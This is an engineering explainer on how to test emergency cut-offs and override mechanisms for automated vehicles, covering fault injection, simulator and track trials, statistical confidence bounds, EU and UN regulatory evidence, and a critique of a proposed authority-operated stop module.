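A circuit with 40 parts and wires, each of which can fail in three ways, has 120 single faults. An engineer can work through those in a few days, but not the roughly 7,000 possible pairs. In practice, the engineer finds the single faults that the circuit does not reveal, then combines only those with a second fault.

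On the bench, the engineer creates the same faults in real hardware, for example by placing a short wire across a relay's contacts to imitate a weld. Stored energy can allow commands to continue after the relay opens, so the clock should stop when the last command reaches the actuator's connector.

Wen and Tan tested their two-channel emergency stop this way at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They first checked the normal sequence. Pressing the button put both channels into the stop state, and neither could run again until someone had released the button and pressed reset. They then introduced four faults in one channel and watched the other:

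- They unplugged the wire from the first of the channel's two stop-button contacts, and then the wire from the second.
- They typed commands that made the channel report a fault in the logic for the first contact, and then for the second.

The other channel detected the disagreement each time and entered its fault state. Swapping the channels gave the same results. In a separate test, altering the checksum that a channel calculates over its own program caused a mismatch, which the channel detected.

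All the tests passed, but they covered fairly easy faults. The stop button has normally closed contacts, so an unplugged wire has the same effect as a pressed button, and the channel defaults to stopping. The reported cases don't include the more dangerous fault, a short circuit across a contact, which keeps a press from being detected. To test it, an engineer has to create the short and then press the button.

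The typed commands set the channel's fault flag directly, so they tested how the system responds to the flag, but not whether the self-tests would detect a damaged memory cell or processor. Wen and Tan report that detection took "one monitoring cycle" and give no measured time in milliseconds, although their design waits for a disagreement to last 30 milliseconds.

The thesis also states that a trip in either channel drove the "system output" to a safe condition, which can refer only to the prototype's indicator lamps. It is good evidence that the two channels monitor each other, but it provides no evidence about stopping a vehicle. Its list of future work includes inputs stuck at one level, clock faults, power disturbances, vibration and extreme temperatures.

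### Simulated driving, then a real track

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect the real driving computer, cut-off and vehicle controllers to a simulator. The simulator supplies the sensor signals and calculates how the car would move, so the team can freeze the computer in the middle of a bend without endangering anyone. For the 88-metre bend at 50 km/h in the earlier steering example, the system would pass if a backup restored steering within 240 milliseconds.

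Whether a test exposes a weakness can depend on when the fault occurs. Suppose that switching between two modes leaves the car unprotected for 50 milliseconds in every ten seconds. A fault at a random moment has a one in 200 chance of landing in that gap, so the team would need about 600 random faults for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. The team can test the gap much faster by aiming faults at the mode changes, and can save random faults for finding weaknesses that nobody thought of.

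The simulator may also be wrong. If the simulated car stops in 19 metres and the real one needs 23, the simulated results at other speeds are suspect too. The team should therefore check the simulator against a few track runs before relying on thousands of simulated stops.

On the track, the team should increase the speed in steps and take measurements with instruments that do not depend on the driving computer. Load matters most for a stored-energy brake, which applies the same force however heavy the vehicle is. A brake that slows an 1,800-kilogram car at 7 m/s² will slow the same car at about 5.5 m/s² when it is loaded to 2,300 kilograms, as long as the tyres grip. The braking distance from 50 km/h grows from 13.8 to 17.6 metres.

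Testing stops at four speeds, with two loads, on wet and dry surfaces, and on straight and curved roads gives 32 combinations. Running each combination five times takes 160 stops, which is feasible in a few weeks. Each run has to pass individually, because a car that leaves its lane in one stop out of five can still have an average path well inside the lane.

### People who do not know what is coming

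Volunteers who know they are in an emergency takeover study will expect an emergency. To measure how people react when surprised, researchers have to present the drive as something else, such as a test of ride comfort, and keep it uneventful for at least half an hour before the emergency. On a track, the obstacle can be a foam car. An ethics committee should approve the deception, and the researchers should explain it to each participant afterwards.

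Only a participant's first event counts, so every data point needs a new person, which makes the trials expensive. The main result should be whether the person avoided the obstacle rather than when they first touched the wheel.

The same method works for the other people who may need to stop a vehicle. A researcher can ask a passenger who has never seen the vehicle to stop it, without pointing out the button. The researcher can also send a remote operator a realistic request near the end of a long shift, when a mistake is more likely.

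### Tests in service

A cut-off that passed every test before sale can corrode or weld shut later. While parked before each day's driving, the vehicle can switch off the relays one at a time, check that each opens, and record how long it takes. A relay whose release time rises from 10 to 14 milliseconds over a few months may still be within its limit, but a technician should replace it before it sticks.

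This daily test does not cover the brakes. A workshop can measure their force on rollers once a year, including that of any backup brake. Maintenance can introduce a fault, for example if a technician bridges a relay to move the vehicle and forgets to remove the wire. The vehicle should therefore repeat the relay test after any maintenance.

Real stops provide the most realistic evidence, but they accumulate slowly. Every vehicle should record them in enough detail to show whether the cut-off acted on time. In a year, the fleet of 2,000 vehicles in the earlier failure-rate example needs its cut-offs about 100 times, while its daily relay tests total about a million. Its operator will soon have good evidence about whether the relays work in parked vehicles, but much less about whether the cut-offs can stop a vehicle with a faulty computer.

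### What ten thousand clean trials support

If a cut-off completes n independent trials without a failure, an engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that p, the probability that it fails each time it has to act, is below about 3/n. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per demand |
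|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the calculated result for a single relay tested every 1,000 hours, and confirming it would take 60,000 demands without a failure. The first two rows show why human trials support only modest claims. If 60 unsuspecting drivers all avoid the obstacle, up to 5 per cent of drivers might still hit it. If three of the 60 hit it, that upper limit rises to about 12 per cent.

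The approximation is slightly too pessimistic for very small samples. For the eight cross-checking faults at Chalmers, the exact formula gives a bound of 31 per cent. Even that is optimistic, because the researchers chose eight different faults, whereas the formula applies only to repeated trials drawn at random from the conditions of real use.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. An automatic rig that presses a stop button every ten seconds completes 10,000 trials in 28 hours. If it tests one relay in a warm, dry laboratory, the results provide almost no evidence about the next relay off the production line or a connector exposed to road salt for two winters. The bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ then applies only to that relay on that day in that laboratory. Spreading the trials over 20 combinations of temperature, voltage and load is much better, but each combination then has only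 500 trials and its own bound of 0.6 per cent.

A team can also spoil the statistics by restarting a test after a failure. A cut-off that fails on average three times in 10,000 demands has a 5 per cent chance of completing 10,000 demands without failing. If the team discards each failed run as a "test error", the chance of a clean run within five attempts is 23 per cent. A reviewer should ask for every run, including the abandoned ones. If the team corrects a real defect, however, the count has to restart at zero, since the earlier trials tested a different design.

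The same rule applies to rates per hour, with hours in place of trials. The fleet of 2,000 vehicles would have to drive for three years without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone that such failures occur less than once in ten million hours. Showing that they occur less than once in a hundred million hours would take 30 years. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate such rates from the failure rates of the parts, and use tests to check the assumptions.

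### Overriding a car that parks itself

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) sets requirements, including override tests, for *automated valet parking*, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off area and a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The regulation is a step towards approving such cars in unlimited numbers. Previously, manufacturers could register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year.

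Two of the tests concern overrides, and both begin with the car driving itself:

- **From outside.** A person performs the override action, and the car then has to be able to leave its minimal risk condition.
- **From inside.** A person uses the driving controls, and the car continues according to a strategy that the manufacturer has declared.

The inside test does not necessarily require the car to stop. A manufacturer could declare that the car pauses when someone presses the brake and then continues. If the system allows no occupants, it may operate only when no person or animal is in the car, so the inside override is a safeguard in case the check for occupants fails.

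In four further tests, the tester introduces a failure by interrupting the wireless link to the car park's equipment, disconnecting a sensor that monitors the car's path, creating a critical fault in the car park's system, or disabling a relevant system in the vehicle. In other tests, the tester covers a sensor or places an object on the car's path, including just after the start of a ramp and behind a curve.

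That object is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies it. The definition is weak because a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could pass with a larger dummy. The approval authority should ask which people in a car park are smaller than the test object.

The authority also sets the pass and fail criteria, and the regulation gives no maximum time for an override to take effect. At 30 km/h, a car with 0.35 seconds of delay and 7 m/s² of braking stops in about 8 metres. If the outside override is a phone app whose signal takes another second to reach the car, the car needs about 16 metres. A sensible criterion would limit the time between the person's action and the car stopping, at the car's top speed on the steepest downward ramp it will use.

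The regulation lists the override and failure tests separately, so a car could pass both without anyone testing whether a person can override it while its driving computer is frozen. A hardware cut-off is needed mainly for that situation. The authority may request additional scenarios, and it should request this one first.

### Evidence for the UN regulation

For European approval, the parent regulation on EUR-Lex requires documentation from the manufacturer as well as tests, because automated driving is too complex for a fixed set of tests. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 relies more on documentation. Its central document is the safety case, which must support each claim with an argument and evidence.

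For a cut-off, one claim might be that the car stops in its lane if the driving computer freezes. The argument could be that a watchdog detects the freeze, a relay removes the computer's commands, and a second controller steers and brakes. Each step needs evidence from the tests above, and so does the unstated assumption that the second controller still has power, which is where a reviewer is most likely to find a gap.

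According to Connected Automated Driving, the evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Gardner (2026) emphasises in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is sufficient. Inside Global Tech adds that the regulator also audits the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Drivers holding a phone are easy to foresee, so a manufacturer that tested its takeover window only on alert drivers should expect questions.

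The parallel rules for countries without type approval have similar requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence does not convince them. A proposed amendment from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. It would also require them to describe how the system responds to failures, whether through a fallback, redundant or different systems, or the loss of some automated functions.

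The draft sets no numerical performance limits, as Sidley notes. This suits cut-offs, since the right delay differs between a shuttle and a motorway car. But without set limits, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by deriving each limit from a hazard, as with the 240-millisecond limit for steering, and setting it before testing.

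### The Sovereign Interrupt Module

A June 2026 proposal shows how to apply these standards to a design on paper. *From Specification to Silicon* (Reichwein, 2026) presents a test plan for the "Sovereign Interrupt Module", a device that would let a public authority slow or stop any autonomous vehicle. Reichwein founded AI², the Nashville company that published the post. The module has three layers: one at the boundary of the driving computer, one that cuts power through a relay, and one that controls the brakes.

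The post is a plan and reports no results, although Reichwein calls it "the first empirical proof that the architecture works". The plan has four phases over 360 days:

1. **Logic on a programmable chip.** The module receives 10,000 simulated stop signals, some valid and others invalid, replayed or forged. It must accept every valid signal and reject all the others.
2. **Vehicle network hardware on a bench.** The module must begin a controlled slowdown within 200 milliseconds of an authenticated stop signal. It must not do so when a simulated tunnel blocks its radio.
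3. **A test vehicle on a closed course.** The team tries three levels of response at 15, 35, 55 and 75 mph.
4. **A simulated fleet.** The central system must detect a failure shared by many of 10,000 virtual vehicles within 45 seconds.

The order is sensible, and the plan sets most of its criteria in advance. However, the 10,000 signals are weaker evidence than they appear. If a quarter of them are valid, a perfect result gives an upper bound of 3/2,500 on the rate of missed stops, or about one in 830. Repeating the same message to the same logic adds almost no information, so the team would have to vary the timing, voltage and message contents. The bound means very little for forged signals, because an attacker searches for a message that works instead of sending messages at random.

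This phase involves no relay, brake or vehicle, so even 10,000 perfect results would leave the stop itself untested.

The 200-millisecond criterion covers only the start of the response. At 75 mph (121 km/h), a car travels 6.7 metres in that time. With brakes that take 0.6 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², it needs about 97 metres to stop, so a module could meet the criterion and still stop the car too late. Timing also starts at an authenticated signal, so it probably excludes the time needed to send and check the command. The track phase should reveal slow braking, but the plan doesn't specify the number of runs, the loads or a wet surface.

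Spurious trips need more testing than one tunnel simulation. Under the plan, a vehicle that detects jamming slows down, so anyone with a strong jammer could slow every equipped vehicle within range. A vehicle also slows down anywhere after 180 seconds without an authenticated signal, although a separate line in the plan allows 300 seconds in a known tunnel. Traffic in a tunnel can stand still for longer than either limit, so the tests should include a congested tunnel.

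### A retrofit with an unknown failsafe

Reichwein also wants to retrofit the module to existing vehicles, whose controllers exchange messages over a shared pair of wires called a *CAN bus*. The module would connect to this network but could not rewrite the driving computer's instructions. Instead, it would force the network into an error state, which is supposed to trigger the vehicle's existing failsafe.

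The vehicle may have no safe response if the module disrupts the whole CAN network. A controller that detects too many errors in its own transmissions goes "bus-off", meaning that it stops transmitting. Engineers usually design for one controller dropping out, but disrupting the whole network may cause the brake, steering and motor controllers to lose contact with each other at once. The motor may cut out while the brake controller receives no request to brake, so the car coasts. In a car with a driver, the failsafe may be a warning light that relies on the driver to brake, which does not work in an empty robotaxi.

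The module's own brake layer could solve the problem if it has a separate connection to the brakes. Commands sent over the network that the first layer has just disrupted will not arrive.

Reichwein claims that the retrofit has the advantage of needing no cooperation from the manufacturer beyond physical access to the vehicle. But the manufacturer knows what each controller does when messages stop, and without that information installers would have to find out by experiment, for every model and perhaps after every software update. Reichwein also says the retrofit would have 80 per cent of the capability of a factory-fitted module, but does not explain where the figure comes from.

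The second phase measures how quickly the module can disrupt the network, but it is more important to measure what the vehicle does next. For each vehicle model, the team should disrupt the network in a simulated bend at 100 km/h with the real controllers connected, then repeat the test on a track, starting at walking pace. The vehicle passes if it stops in its lane with its brake lights on and nobody touching the controls. A model that fails needs a different connection, such as a relay in the driving computer's transmit line, so that the other controllers can still communicate with each other.

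### Reviewer's checklist

| Subject | Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Does the cut-off still work when the driving computer, its power supply and its network connection fail together? | A bench test with all three disabled at once | The stop request passes through the driving computer |
| Safe state | What does the vehicle do after a cut at top speed in a bend? | Track runs with a full load on a wet surface | A reference to an "existing failsafe" that nobody has tested |
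| Measured delay | How long does it take from the fault to standstill? | Time-stamped records of every run, including the slowest | A figure that stops when the relay opens or the brakes begin to act |
| Hidden faults | Which faults can go unnoticed, and for how long? | A list with test intervals, and proof that the self-test catches a bridged contact | Tests that only set a fault flag |
| Human response | How many unprepared people act in time, and what does the vehicle do for the rest? | First responses from people who did not expect the event | An average from practised volunteers |
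| Spurious trips | How often will the fleet stop for no reason, and where will the vehicles be? | Trips per million hours in normal driving, with the crashes they caused | Results only from runs with a fault |
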